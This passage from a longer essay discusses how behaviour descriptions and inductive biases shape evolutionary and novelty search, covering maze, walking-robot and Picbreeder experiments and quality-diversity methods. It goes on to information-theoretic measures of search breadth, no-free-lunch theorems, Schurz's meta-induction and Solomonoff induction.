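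In the hard maze, a robot's positions at different moments were strongly correlated. This is a rival explanation for why the 400-number description succeeded, since most of the extra numbers would have repeated information already in the stopping point. For many kinds of data, a point's nearest and farthest neighbours become almost equally distant as the number of dimensions grows, as Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) note in *BR-NS*. If the 400 numbers had varied independently, novelty scores would probably have been of little use to the search.

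Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good behaviour description may be as hard as solving the original problem, and that in its use of prior knowledge novelty search is "not so different from other optimization methods after all". They do allow it one advantage, which is that the designer only has to know which features affect success, whereas someone who hand-crafts an objective to reward intermediate steps also has to know how those features affect it.

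The maze results suggest that their conclusion is too strong for some tasks. In the hard maze, grids of 8 by 8 squares and finer all worked about equally well, as did descriptions of 2 to 400 numbers, so a designer had plenty of room for error. But a designer can't tell from the novelty formula that a description is bad, as with closeness to the goal or the wrong fold.

### A robot that walks

Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search outside mazes, using a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Researchers often make this task easier by building in symmetry or a regular rhythm, but Lehman and Stanley deliberately left these out. Objective-based search scored the robot by the square of the distance it travelled. Novelty search recorded how far and in which direction the robot's centre of mass had moved after each second.

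Across 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average and those from objective-based search 2.88 metres. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from objective-based search walked 6.8 metres. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40 per cent of the objective-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

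Here too the behaviour description helped. New positions for the centre of mass lie mostly farther out, and a robot can reach them only by staying upright for longer. The description also squares the distances, so robots at 3 and 4 metres differ by 7 units, while robots at 1 and 2 metres differ by only 3. A robot that has walked farther than any other therefore gets a high novelty score. Open ground harmed the search in the maze, where the target was a particular spot inside, but on this task the experimenters wanted the robot to go outwards. The scoring rule is agnostic about what is good or bad, as Lehman and Stanley say of novelty search, but the behaviour description suited the target well.

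NEAT's preference for small networks could also be a source of bias. In both tasks, novelty search's solutions had about a third as many connections as those from objective-based search (88 versus 273 for the walking robots). The maze result doesn't depend on starting small, however. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced it in 2009 with randomly structured networks, and that rewarding novelty alone was still the fastest way to find solutions. Nobody appears to have run the same check on the 400-number description, where NEAT's preference was supposed to matter most.

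### Aiming at a picture that already exists

*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested whether an objective-based search could breed six pictures that Picbreeder users had already bred. A small network of mathematical functions draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a shade of grey. The search used the same kind of network and the same software as Picbreeder, but a program replaced the users and scored each candidate by how closely its pixels matched the target.

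Each run lasted up to 30,000 generations with 150 pictures in each, and each target had 20 runs.

| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Users bred the skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, about 1,100 in all, while each failed attempt to copy it went through 4.5 million. Even the successful copies were needlessly complex. The original crescent uses 7 connections, while its copies averaged 26.

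The pixel comparison is the obvious possible cause of the failures. To test this, Woolley and Stanley gave the search the correct network structure for the simplest picture and left only five connection strengths to tune, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They argue that a more accurate comparison would do worse, because the ancestors of the eye and the skull looked nothing like them. One of the skull's ancestors resembled a doughnut, which would score badly on any measure of resemblance. Their argument is plausible, but they didn't try another measure, and one that rewarded a shared symmetry before matching pixels might have done better.

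The experiment is weaker evidence against objectives than its headline result suggests, because Woolley and Stanley chose as targets pictures that users had already found. They acknowledge that a human user would also find it virtually impossible to re-evolve the skull from scratch. The results therefore show that finding some picture worth keeping is much easier than reaching a given one, not that Picbreeder is better at reaching a picture named in advance. Woolley and Stanley propose judging search methods by the variety of what they discover.

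Picbreeder also had a strong bias. Its networks receive each pixel's distance from the centre as an input, which favours round and symmetrical pictures, and people selected the pictures by taste. The experiment kept the networks' bias but replaced human taste with resemblance to a target. It is good evidence that the selection rule matters greatly, but it doesn't compare a biased search with an unbiased one.

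### Hand-made and learned descriptions

Many recent experiments use *quality-diversity search*, which combines novelty with an explicit score. The designer divides the behaviour space into cells, and the search tries to fill each cell with the best candidate of that kind. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the contact pattern of a walking robot's feet as a typical behaviour description. The standard measure of success, the QD-score, is the sum of the best candidates' scores across the filled cells.

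Designers have usually written the descriptions by hand. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) notes that this takes expertise and can miss important relationships, and that descriptions learned from labelled examples can inherit biases from those examples. Descriptions can also be learned from the search's own candidates. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) records how often a controller visits each situation and what it does there. It turns this record into a long list of numbers, then compresses the list to the few dimensions along which the controllers differ most.

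On six simulated control tasks, they compared their method with search on hand-made descriptions and with Aurora, an earlier method that learns a description by training a network to compress the situations a robot reaches. To score all the methods the same way, they sorted each method's controllers into the hand-made cells and computed the QD-score, given here in tens of thousands.

| Task | Hand-made description | Aurora | AutoQD |
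|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 182.6 | 5.6 | 361.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 24.9 | 11.4 | 30.8 |
| Hopper | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Swimmer | 11.1 | 8.1 | 21.3 |
| Walker2d | 11.4 | 7.7 | 18.4 |
| BipedalWalker | 1.8 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

All three columns use the same underlying search algorithm, so the differences come from the description. On the Ant task, the better of the two learned descriptions scored 65 times as high as the other. Each average comes from only three runs, and the lead over the hand-made description on HalfCheetah is small compared with the variation between runs.

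Surprisingly, AutoQD beat the hand-made description even when scored on the hand-made description's own cells, possibly because some of those cells are impossible to fill. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) gives the example of a walker whose feet never touch the ground, and reports that a grid with many unreachable cells makes stepping stones harder to find.

These results confirm the older pattern that the description largely determines what a search finds, and they show that a learned description is not always a good one. Aurora did worse than the hand-made description on five of the six tasks. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD collected many ways of sliding along slowly, which were diverse but not very useful. On Walker2d, it seems to have given too much weight to the feet, and it missed gaits that lift the legs fully. On two other measures of diversity, AutoQD did worse than the hand-made description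 on Walker2d and worse than Aurora on HalfCheetah.

The designer still influences the search. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis weight each controller by its score before choosing the dimensions, so the learned description captures differences among good controllers more than among bad ones. The method openly seeks high scores, but the objective also enters through the behaviour space, where it helps to define which differences count as diversity.

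*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) uses a ready-made image model to describe behaviour with 2,560 numbers, but the designer still has to choose how many cells to divide the behaviours into. Quality drops with too many cells because there is too little competition, while with too few, competition removes diversity.

Researchers usually evaluate a learned description using a hand-made one. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) has a language model propose the descriptions for a robot arm's tasks, but measures the variety of the results in a behaviour space that an expert designed. This is reasonable, since the aim is to find differences that people care about, but it gives a learned description credit only for differences that an expert thought of.

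### Language models as judges and generators

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models rewrite programs and a filter rejects any proposal too similar to an existing one. The filter compares embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the code, and its similarity threshold is 0.95. On a circle-packing problem, this filter improved the results substantially, and adding a language model as a second judge of novelty helped only a little. Because the system also scores its programs, the experiment tests a novelty filter inside an objective-based search, which is a milder use of novelty than Lehman and Stanley's.

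*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) prints the instructions for such a judge. The judge must count differences in algorithm, structure, features and numerical settings, and ignore renamed variables, formatting and comments. These instructions are a behaviour description written in prose. They mention twice that a difference matters if it could change the program's performance, and they list "optimizations" among the changes to look for. This is sensible by Kistemaker and Whiteson's standard, since it separates programs with different prospects, but it also means that the judge's criterion for novelty already takes success into account. The experiments use a second set of instructions for tasks that don't involve code.

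*From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) reports that novelty alone was not enough for a language model that designs neural networks and learns from its own accepted designs. Without a novelty filter, near-copies piled up, although the designs stayed reasonably accurate. When the filter was used without requiring at least 40 per cent accuracy after one round of training, it kept admitting weak designs, and novelty didn't steer the model towards networks that learn quickly. The accuracy threshold works like the minimum standard that Lehman and Stanley added for open spaces.

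A judge can choose only among the candidates it receives, so the program that generates them is another source of bias. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) ran 150 chains in which a language model modified a program 300 times in a row. The chains used 50 differently worded prompts and starting programs of several sizes. In 71 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. In 87 per cent, it used fewer than 20 distinct program structures, and the median chain used about 10. For most prompts, the model returned to earlier programs far more often than a traditional method that replaces random parts of the code. The size of the starting program made only a modest difference.

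In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) changed the generators directly, using language models to write programs that fight one another in Core War, a game played inside a simulated computer. Four different models, working on separate machines and sharing their best programs, filled 80.6 per cent of the cells in the behaviour space, compared with 63.0 per cent for a single machine making the same total number of model calls. The QD-score was 45.90 for the four machines and 20.46 for the single machine. Donaghy and Rastogi credit the mix of models, each with its own bias about what to write. But this comparison alone can't show how much of the gain came from the mix, because it also splits the search across four machines.

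## How can the breadth of a bias be measured?

Donaghy and Rastogi's four models filled a larger share of their behaviour space than a single machine did. That share is a rough measure of *breadth*, which is how many different targets a search does better on than neutral sampling would, and by how much. A search can gain an advantage on more targets by accepting a smaller advantage, or the reverse. The proposed measures mostly capture either the number of targets or the size of the advantage, and they can rank the same two searches differently.

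### Two searches over 1,024 candidates

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates, divided into 64 separate targets of 16. Neutral sampling, here uniform, hits any given target with probability 1/64. Search A puts half its probability on one target and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 1,008 candidates. Search B spreads its probability evenly over the 256 candidates in 16 of the targets, including the one A samples most, and never samples the rest.

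| Targets | Chance of hitting each | Gain over neutral sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 1/2 | +5 bits |
| A's other 63 | 1/126 | −0.98 bits |
| B's 16 | 1/16 | +2 bits |
| B's other 48 | 0 | minus infinity |

The gain is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the search's chance to the neutral chance, so each extra bit doubles the chance of success. A search's chances over the 64 targets must add up to 1. The sum is 1/2 + 63/126 for A and 16/16 for B. Both searches therefore average 1/64, which is the neutral chance. The conservation theorem gives the same average over all possible targets of 16, including those that overlap more than one of these 64.

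### The gain on one target

Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, call the gain "active information" and write it as

$$I_+ = \log_2 \frac{q}{p},$$

where $q$ is the search's chance of hitting the target and $p$ is the neutral chance. To use it, one needs a named target and both chances.

The hard maze gives rough values if the baseline is the same algorithm with random scores, which succeeded in 4 of 40 runs. Novelty search gained about 3.3 bits over this baseline when it recorded stopping points and about 1.5 bits when it recorded only closeness to the goal, while objective-based search lost 0.4 bits. The decimals are unreliable because the baseline rests on only four successes.

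The maximum gain depends on the target. In the example, no search can gain more than 6 bits, because a gain of 6 bits means certain success. For a target of 512 candidates, the maximum is 1 bit. The gain also depends on the number of neutral draws used for comparison. Suppose the target is a single candidate and a search finds it half the time within 256 draws. Its gain is 9 bits against one neutral draw, but only 1 bit against 256 neutral draws without repeats.

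A more basic problem is that the gain on one target gives no information about the gains on others. Dembski and Marks average the gains over separate targets that together cover the whole list, weighting each target by its neutral chance, and prove that this average is never positive. For A it is −0.88 bits, and for B it is minus infinity, because B never samples some of the targets. If B moved 1 per cent of its probability to the neglected candidates, its average would still be −4.2 bits. An average in bits penalizes neglect so heavily that B looks much worse than A, even if nobody will ever want the neglected targets.

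Dembski is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, the view that a designer made some features of living things. He and Marks argue that successful searches do not arise spontaneously. Tellgren (2007), in *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"*, correctly points out that they have taken the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities and renamed it information, so one can use the measure without accepting their argument. A gain of 5 bits means only that a search suits a target, whether or not anyone arranged the match.

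### Counting the targets a search serves

Another approach is to count the separate targets on which a search reaches a fixed gain. A search that gains at least $b$ bits on a target must hit it with a chance of at least $2^b/64$. These chances add up to at most 1, so the search can reach that gain on at most $64/2^b$ targets.

| Gain of at least | Most targets any search can serve | Search A | Search B |
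|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 32 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 bits | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 2 | 1 | 0 |

B is as broad as possible at 2 bits of advantage but helps with no targets at 3 bits. A is therefore the broader search if a strong advantage is needed, while B is broader if a fourfold improvement is enough, so a count of targets should be given with the level of advantage used.

The count also depends on what qualifies as a target. If every set of 16 candidates qualifies, the ranking at 2 bits reverses. Each of A's 16 favourite candidates has a chance of 1/32, so any set that contains at least two of them has a gain of more than 2 bits, and about 2.4 per cent of all possible sets do. B reaches 2 bits only on sets that lie wholly inside its 256 candidates, which is about one set in six billion. The narrow search now appears to serve far more targets, but nearly all of them are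 arbitrary sets that happen to include a couple of its favourites, so the count is informative only if someone first chooses which sets are worth finding.

In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) counts problems instead of targets, where a problem is a target paired with the information that the search receives. He shows that a search can reach a success rate of $q$ per draw on at most a fraction $p/q$ of all problems. In the example, a success rate of one half is possible on at most one problem in 32. The fraction weights all problems equally, so the reply that real problems are a small and unusual selection applies here too.

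Pairing targets with information does reveal a difference between novelty search and objective-based search. Novelty search breeds the same robots whichever spot the experimenter counts as success, so one list of chances describes it, as with A and B. An objective-based search gets a different score for each target and, if the scores are good, can reach all 64 targets in turn. It would look far broader than B, but only because someone supplied 64 different scores.

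Montañez also proves a limit on how much such help can achieve:

$$q \le \frac{I(T;F) + D + 1}{-\log_2 p}.$$

$I(T;F)$ is the average number of bits that the score, or other information, reveals about the target. $D$ measures how predictable the target was beforehand. If the neutral chance is $2^{-90}$, a search that succeeds on half its draws needs at least 44 bits from these two sources together.

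### The spread of outcomes

The gain and the count both need targets. Lauw, Macias and colleagues (2019), in *The Bias-Expressivity Trade-off*, avoid them by measuring how evenly a search distributes its probability over the candidates. They average the search's probabilities over all the information it might receive, and take the entropy of the result:

$$H = -\sum_x P(x) \log_2 P(x).$$

*Entropic expressivity* measures the breadth of a search by its entropy. A search with an entropy of $H$ bits is as spread out as uniform sampling over $2^H$ candidates. Uniform sampling of the whole list has 10 bits, B has 8 and A has 7.99.

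By this measure, A and B are almost identical. When a search samples evenly within each target, as here, its entropy falls short of 10 bits by its average gain, weighted by how often the search itself hits each target. B, which mildly prefers sixteen targets, gains 2 bits every time. A, which strongly prefers one target, gains 5 bits half the time and loses 0.98 bits the other half, for an average gain of 2.01 bits.

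Lauw and colleagues prove that bias limits entropy. If $\varepsilon$ is the bias towards some target, then

$$H \le \log_2 |\Omega| - 2\varepsilon^2,$$

where $|\Omega|$ is the number of candidates. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently two distributions can treat the same set when the distributions are close overall. Their summary is that no algorithm can be both highly biased and highly expressive.

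The formula is much weaker than the summary. A's bias towards its favourite is 0.5 − 1/64, or about 0.48, so the formula caps A's entropy at 9.53 bits, well above the actual 7.99. Since a bias can't exceed 1, the cap is never more than 2 bits below the maximum possible entropy, however large the space. Rearranged to limit bias by entropy, the formula gives B a maximum bias of 1, so it doesn't restrict B's bias.

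A second theorem in the same paper gives the exact range of entropies. A search that hits a target of 16 candidates half the time can have an entropy anywhere from 1 bit, if it only ever samples two candidates, to 7.99 bits, if it spreads each half of its probability as evenly as it can, as A does. A search that always hits a target of $k$ candidates has at most $\log_2 k$ bits, or 4 bits for a target of 16. The summary is therefore right about extreme bias towards a small target, but a search that always hits a target of 512 candidates can have 9 of the possible 10 bits.

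### Spread that comes from responding and spread that doesn't

Lauw and colleagues describe an expressive algorithm as one that adapts to changing data. But uniform random sampling has the highest possible entropy and never adapts, so entropy can't be measuring adaptation alone. In a later paper from the same laboratory, *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting*, Bashir, Montañez and colleagues (2020) separate adaptation from scatter. They show that the information a learner draws from its data equals its entropic expressivity minus the scatter, which is the average entropy that remains once the data are known.

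Suppose search C receives a clue that points to one of B's 256 candidates, each equally often, and always samples that candidate. Averaged over the clues, C samples each candidate with the same probability as B, so its entropy is also 8 bits. C's entropy comes entirely from responding to the clue, while B's comes entirely from random sampling. If the clues always point to a candidate in the target, C succeeds every time on targets that B hits on average once in sixteen draws.

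Averaging can also hide what happens within a run. A search that picks one of B's 16 targets at random at the start and samples only that target has the same average probabilities as B over many runs. But in 50 draws, B finds any given one of the 16 in about 96 per cent of runs, and the other search finds it in about 6 per cent. This matters for novelty search, whose advocates claim that a single run ranges widely. In Salehi and colleagues' spiral experiment, for example, novelty search needed a much larger archive to cover the space reliably in one run.

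### Tasks that nobody had in mind

For a real search, nobody knows the probabilities in these formulas, but an empirical test doesn't require them. Once the design is finished, the experimenter collects tasks that the designer didn't have in mind and counts how many the search solves. The test needs a source of tasks and a baseline that gets the same number of draws.

It also needs many trials. Lauw and colleagues proved that 738 sampled cases are enough to estimate a bias to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. That margin is too wide to be much use in the example, where the neutral chance is only about 0.016, and narrowing it to 0.01 takes about 18,400 cases.

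The result depends heavily on where the tasks come from. Suppose each search gets 50 independent draws per task.

| Source of the tasks | Uniform sampling | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 targets equally | 54% | 34% | 24% |
| Only B's 16 targets | 54% | 37% | 96% |

In the top row, uniform sampling does best because A uses half its draws on a single target and B can never hit 48 of the 64. B does worst, even though it serves the most targets at 2 bits. In the bottom row, B solves nearly everything. The test therefore measures how well a search's bias matches the tasks the testers supply, which is often what a user wants to know but isn't breadth in general.

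Testers can also favour a search without meaning to. A test made up of pictures like Woolley and Stanley's six would favour Picbreeder, whose users had already found those six. Even tasks that the designer didn't foresee may come from people who share the designer's training and idea of a sensible task.

Testing an agent on every possible task still requires deciding how much each task counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, for example, in theory scores an agent across all computable environments and gives the simpler ones more weight. Hibbard (2008) shows that the measure is unbiased only under a constraint on the *universal Turing machine*, the idealised computer that determines which environments count as simple. He also proves a no-free-lunch result for a finite version of the measure.

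### Broad relative to which list?

All these measures of breadth need a reference measure or a choice of tasks that serves the same purpose. Dembski and Marks defend uniform sampling with Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, which requires us to treat possibilities as equally probable when we know nothing that distinguishes them. However, the probabilities this principle assigns depend on how we list the possibilities.

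Suppose the 1,024 candidates are networks that control a robot, and B's 256 networks all leave the robot standing still. Each of the other 768 makes it do something different, and A's favourite target is now one of these. The entropy over networks is still 7.99 bits for A and 8 bits for B, but for the same two searches the entropy over behaviours is about 7 bits for A and 0 for B, because B only ever produces one behaviour.

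The choice of reference measure can even reduce a measured bias to zero. Dembski and Marks allow any distribution as the baseline. If the baseline is uniform sampling over B's 256 candidates, B gains nothing on any target and counts as neutral. Any search counts as neutral when it is used as its own baseline.

The measured gain also depends on which candidates are listed. Adding 1,024 candidates that neither search can ever produce would halve the neutral chance and raise every finite gain by 1 bit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes a related measure, the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, expressed in bits. A commenter on the post points out that someone compressing the human genome may find it no harder to search programs of up to 10 gigabytes than programs of up to 1 gigabyte. Yet a search that only produces programs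 of up to 1 gigabyte would gain about 72 billion more bits when measured against the longer list. The same problem arises for the networks in the maze experiments, which have no size limit.

The measure that Zhu and Van Roy (2026) propose in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* also depends on a baseline, in this case the designer's initial uncertainty, which the designer can at least write down. Their *bit-equivalent* is the least information about its environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the right one of 64 targets and 0 otherwise. If the designer initially considers all the targets equally likely, succeeding half the time requires 2.01 bits. If the designer initially gives one target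 a 50% chance of being right, it requires none, because always choosing that target is enough.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* is a post that reviews several ways of measuring optimisation in bits. A commenter on it writes that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem, basically." That seems right for a single number meant to rank all searches, but it is too pessimistic about comparing two particular searches.

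### Comparing two searches

When two searches share a list and a target, the reference measure cancels. A's gain on its favourite target exceeds B's by

$$\log_2 \frac{q_A}{p} - \log_2 \frac{q_B}{p} = \log_2 \frac{q_A}{q_B} = 3 \text{ bits},$$

whatever $p$ is. Nobody has to agree on what neutral sampling would be to see that A is eight times as likely to hit this target, or that B is nearly eight times as likely to hit any of its other fifteen.

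Neither search can be better on all 64 targets, because each search's chances of drawing them add up to 1. Choosing between them requires a view about which targets are likely, but that view can be vague. Suppose the right target is known to be one of B's 16. B then succeeds on 1 draw in 16, whichever of them it is. A does better only if the probability that the right target is A's favourite exceeds about 11 per cent. A critic who says that B is too broad to be useful, or that A is too narrow, is making a claim about that probability.

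This doesn't work for gains from different lists, because the neutral chances no longer cancel. Five bits in a maze and five bits in a program-writing task are both 32-fold advantages, but over unrelated baselines. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post also objects that scores for optimisers working on different spaces "do not compare meaningfully."

Sometimes one can move both searches onto one list, as Hedayatian and Nikolaidis did when they sorted every method's controllers into the same hand-made cells. Their rankings hold relative to those cells. If one knows which behaviour each network produces, one can turn probabilities over networks into probabilities over behaviours. To go back, one must also decide how to divide each behaviour's probability among the networks that produce it, so a search reported only by its spread over behaviours has no definite breadth on the list of networks.

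## Can a search learn its bias or start from a neutral one?

Choosing between a broad search and a narrow one requires some view about which targets are likely. A program might learn that view by keeping the biases that worked on earlier problems. If it can't, a designer might look for a starting bias so general that it hardly counts as a preference. The usual candidate is a bias toward simple explanations.

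### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the no-free-lunch argument also applies to learning to learn. Suppose a learner must solve $N$ problems, each by finding a function that assigns one of $k$ outputs to each of $n$ inputs. The learner has the complete answers to the first $m$ problems, which is more than experience usually provides. The remaining answers can be filled in $k^{(N-m)n}$ ways, and each of the $k^n$ possible functions is the answer to the next problem in exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of those ways. They prove this by treating the problem's number as an input and the whole function as a single output, and repeating the count used for ordinary learning.

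For example, there are four possible functions with two inputs and yes-or-no outputs. Suppose each of four problems has one of these functions as its answer, and the answer to each of the first two is "always yes". There are 16 possible combinations of answers to the last two problems, and each of the four functions, including "always yes", is the answer to the third problem in four of them.

Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to examine whether evolution, given billions of years, could have found our good biases. The model builds on their earlier example, in which inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18. Each creature in an infinite population computes one function. There is one input each day, and a creature survives only if its output equals that input. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the initial population is spread evenly over all functions, one creature in 6,859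 survives to day four. When the survivors then face a new input, only 1 in 19 survives, the same rate as by chance.

A small initial bias changes this. Suppose one creature in 1,000 starts out computing the function that returns its input, and the rest are spread evenly as before. After three days, about 87 per cent of the survivors compute that function, and about 88 per cent of the survivors live through day four. The same bias does harm if the environment rewards the rival cubic function, which gives the same answers for 4, 8 and 11 but sends 0 to 9. If the fourth input were then 0, only 0.7 per cent would survive, far fewer than by chance.

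Experience can therefore strengthen an existing bias very quickly, but it can't produce one from nothing.

### Keeping what worked

*Cross-validation* is scientists' standard procedure for learning which method to trust. They hide part of the data, let several algorithms predict it from the rest, and choose the one that predicts best. Wolpert compares this with *anti-cross-validation*, which chooses the algorithm that predicts worst. Both procedures turn data into predictions, so both are learning algorithms and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to them.

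Two algorithms from Wolpert's *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) can illustrate this. The majority algorithm predicts whichever label was more common in its examples, and the anti-majority algorithm predicts the other one. Suppose four examples have the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0, and cross-validation hides each in turn. The majority algorithm predicts three of the four hidden labels correctly, and the anti-majority algorithm predicts one. Cross-validation therefore chooses the majority algorithm and predicts 1 for every new input, while anti-cross-validation chooses the anti-majority algorithm and predicts 0.

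There are 16 ways to label four new inputs with 0s and 1s. Cross-validation makes fewer errors than anti-cross-validation on the five labelings with at least three 1s, more on the five with at least three 0s, and the same number on the other six.

Cross-validation and anti-cross-validation make opposite predictions here, so their error rates add up to 100 per cent. Wolpert uses this to show that, for some ways of weighting the possible worlds, anti-cross-validation does better than tossing a coin while cross-validation does worse.

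He makes a similar point about search with two imaginary professors, Smith and Jones. Smith's search algorithms have beaten Jones's on most past problems, and someone has to predict whose will do better next time. The theorems imply that there are as many universes in which Jones now overtakes Smith as universes in which Smith stays ahead, even if Jones always recommends random search.

Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, and he thinks this near-unanimity is striking. People argue about whether to favour smooth functions or short formulas, but almost nobody disputes testing on held-out data, even though the assumption about the world that would justify it is very hard to write down.

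### Following the best available predictor

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks we can justify learning from past success without assuming anything about the world. *In Search for Optimal Methods* (Schurz, 2023) starts from the premise that nobody can show in advance that a method of prediction will be reliable, since the world may be chaotic or hostile. Schurz aims instead to show that a method is *optimal*, meaning that it does as well as the best available alternative, however badly that alternative does.

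*Meta-induction* predicts by looking at the track records of other predictors. Its simplest form copies whichever predictor has done best so far. Suppose there are two predictors, and in every round the one with the better record is wrong and the other is right. Copying the leader then always fails, even though one of the two must be right at least half the time.

Schurz's preferred version takes an average of the predictions, with weights that grow exponentially with each predictor's success. In the hostile case, it gives the two predictors similar weights, makes predictions near the middle, and so gets about half the available score. For $m$ predictors and $n$ rounds, its success rate never falls behind that of the best predictor by more than

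$$1.77\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten predictors, the bound is about 27 percentage points after 100 rounds, 8.5 after 1,000 and 2.7 after 10,000. It holds for every possible sequence of events.

The guarantee covers only *accessible* predictors, whose predictions and track records the user can see. Schurz regards this as no real loss, since nobody could have used the others. If a clairvoyant were always right, meta-induction would soon follow them. He also accepts that meta-induction can't succeed if all the available predictors are bad.

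Schurz's case for ordinary induction, which projects past patterns into the future, is that the mathematics justifies following the best track record, and inductive methods have the best track records so far. This avoids the circular argument that induction will work because it has worked before. That argument is worthless because it could also defend betting against past patterns, which has always failed and so, by its own logic, will now succeed.

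### How can this be consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems?

An example with three rounds of prediction shows how. One predictor always predicts 1, another always predicts 0, and a third copies whichever of the two has been right more often so far, or the first if they are tied. The table shows how many rounds each gets right.

| Outcomes | Always 1 | Always 0 | Copy the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
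| 000 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each column adds up to 12, as the theorems require. But each fixed predictor can fall three rounds behind the other, whereas the copier never falls more than two behind the better of them. The tradeoff is that it does badly on sequences such as 010, where it is wrong every time.

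Wolpert describes results like Schurz's as free lunches in "head-to-head" comparisons. They concern how the errors of two methods compare in each possible world, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems concern each method's average separately. He accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hume's problem of justifying induction. Under the usual theory of rational decision, one should choose the method with the best expected result, and a smaller worst-case shortfall is not a reason to prefer a method. He adds that the guarantees assume someone who reconsiders every predictor after every observation, whereas scientists work with a few theories and seldom switch.

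Schurz's response, *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), argues that the theorems depend on weighting all possible sequences equally. Under those weights, the sequences in which meta-induction keeps a lasting advantage over inferior methods have a total probability of zero. There are still infinitely many of them, and Schurz holds that nobody should exclude them in advance, because they are the only ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance.

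Wolpert had pointed out that the methods also tie if one averages over all possible weightings. Schurz correctly replies that such an average is equivalent to a uniform weighting, but his example doesn't show this. He averages over all possible biases of a coin and gets a probability of one half for heads. That is true of the first toss, but after one head the same average gives a probability of 2/3 for another, so this weighting favours induction.

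Schurz also argues that anti-cross-validation can keep beating cross-validation only while cross-validation has no access to its predictions. Once those predictions join the pool, meta-induction will come to follow them in any world where they do best. Wolpert could then define the opposite of the enlarged method, and this could repeat without end. No pool contains every rival, so Schurz has to restrict his claim to accessible predictors.

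The remaining disagreement is about what makes a method reasonable. Schurz offers much guidance to someone who wants never to do much worse than the available alternatives, but none to someone who wants the best average over all conceivable worlds.

Schurz's results extend from predictions to choices of action, so an open-ended search could use them to switch between behaviour descriptions according to their past success. But it would need a score for success, computed by the same rule in every round, so it could learn its bias this way only if someone gave it an objective for the learning.

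### Weighting every program by its length

Instead of relying on whatever predictors happen to be available, one could try to include all of them. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964. *Solomonoff induction* considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra binary digit of its length. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the resulting probability of a string $x$ as

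$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $U$ is a general-purpose computer, $|p|$ is the length of program $p$, and the sum covers all programs whose output starts with $x$. The weight $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance of typing that program by tossing a coin for each digit. To predict the next digit, one divides the probability of the extended string by $P(x)$.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-digit program alternates 0 and 1 for ever, and a 16-digit program prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 64/65, or about 98.5 per cent.

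The guarantee resembles Schurz's, but it covers infinitely many predictors at once. It measures errors by *log loss*, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when a predictor gave probability $p$ to what then happened. A fifty-fifty prediction therefore has a loss of one bit, and a confident correct one has a loss near zero. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted sum of predictors always gives the data at least the probability that any single member gives them, multiplied by that member's weight. It follows, by taking logarithms, that the sum's total loss exceeds that of a member with weight $w$ by at most $\log_2(1/w)$. For a weight of $2^{-100}$, the excess is at most 100 bits in total, or a ten-thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

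The bound holds whatever process generates the data. Sterkenburg contrasts it with the stronger claim that the method's predictions will converge to the truth, which requires assuming that a computer could simulate the process. That assumption is very general, but it is still an inductive bias.

### Why no machine can run it

A computer can't calculate Solomonoff's sum, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually print the data. An argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 implies that no computable method can replace it, and Sterkenburg gives a short version.

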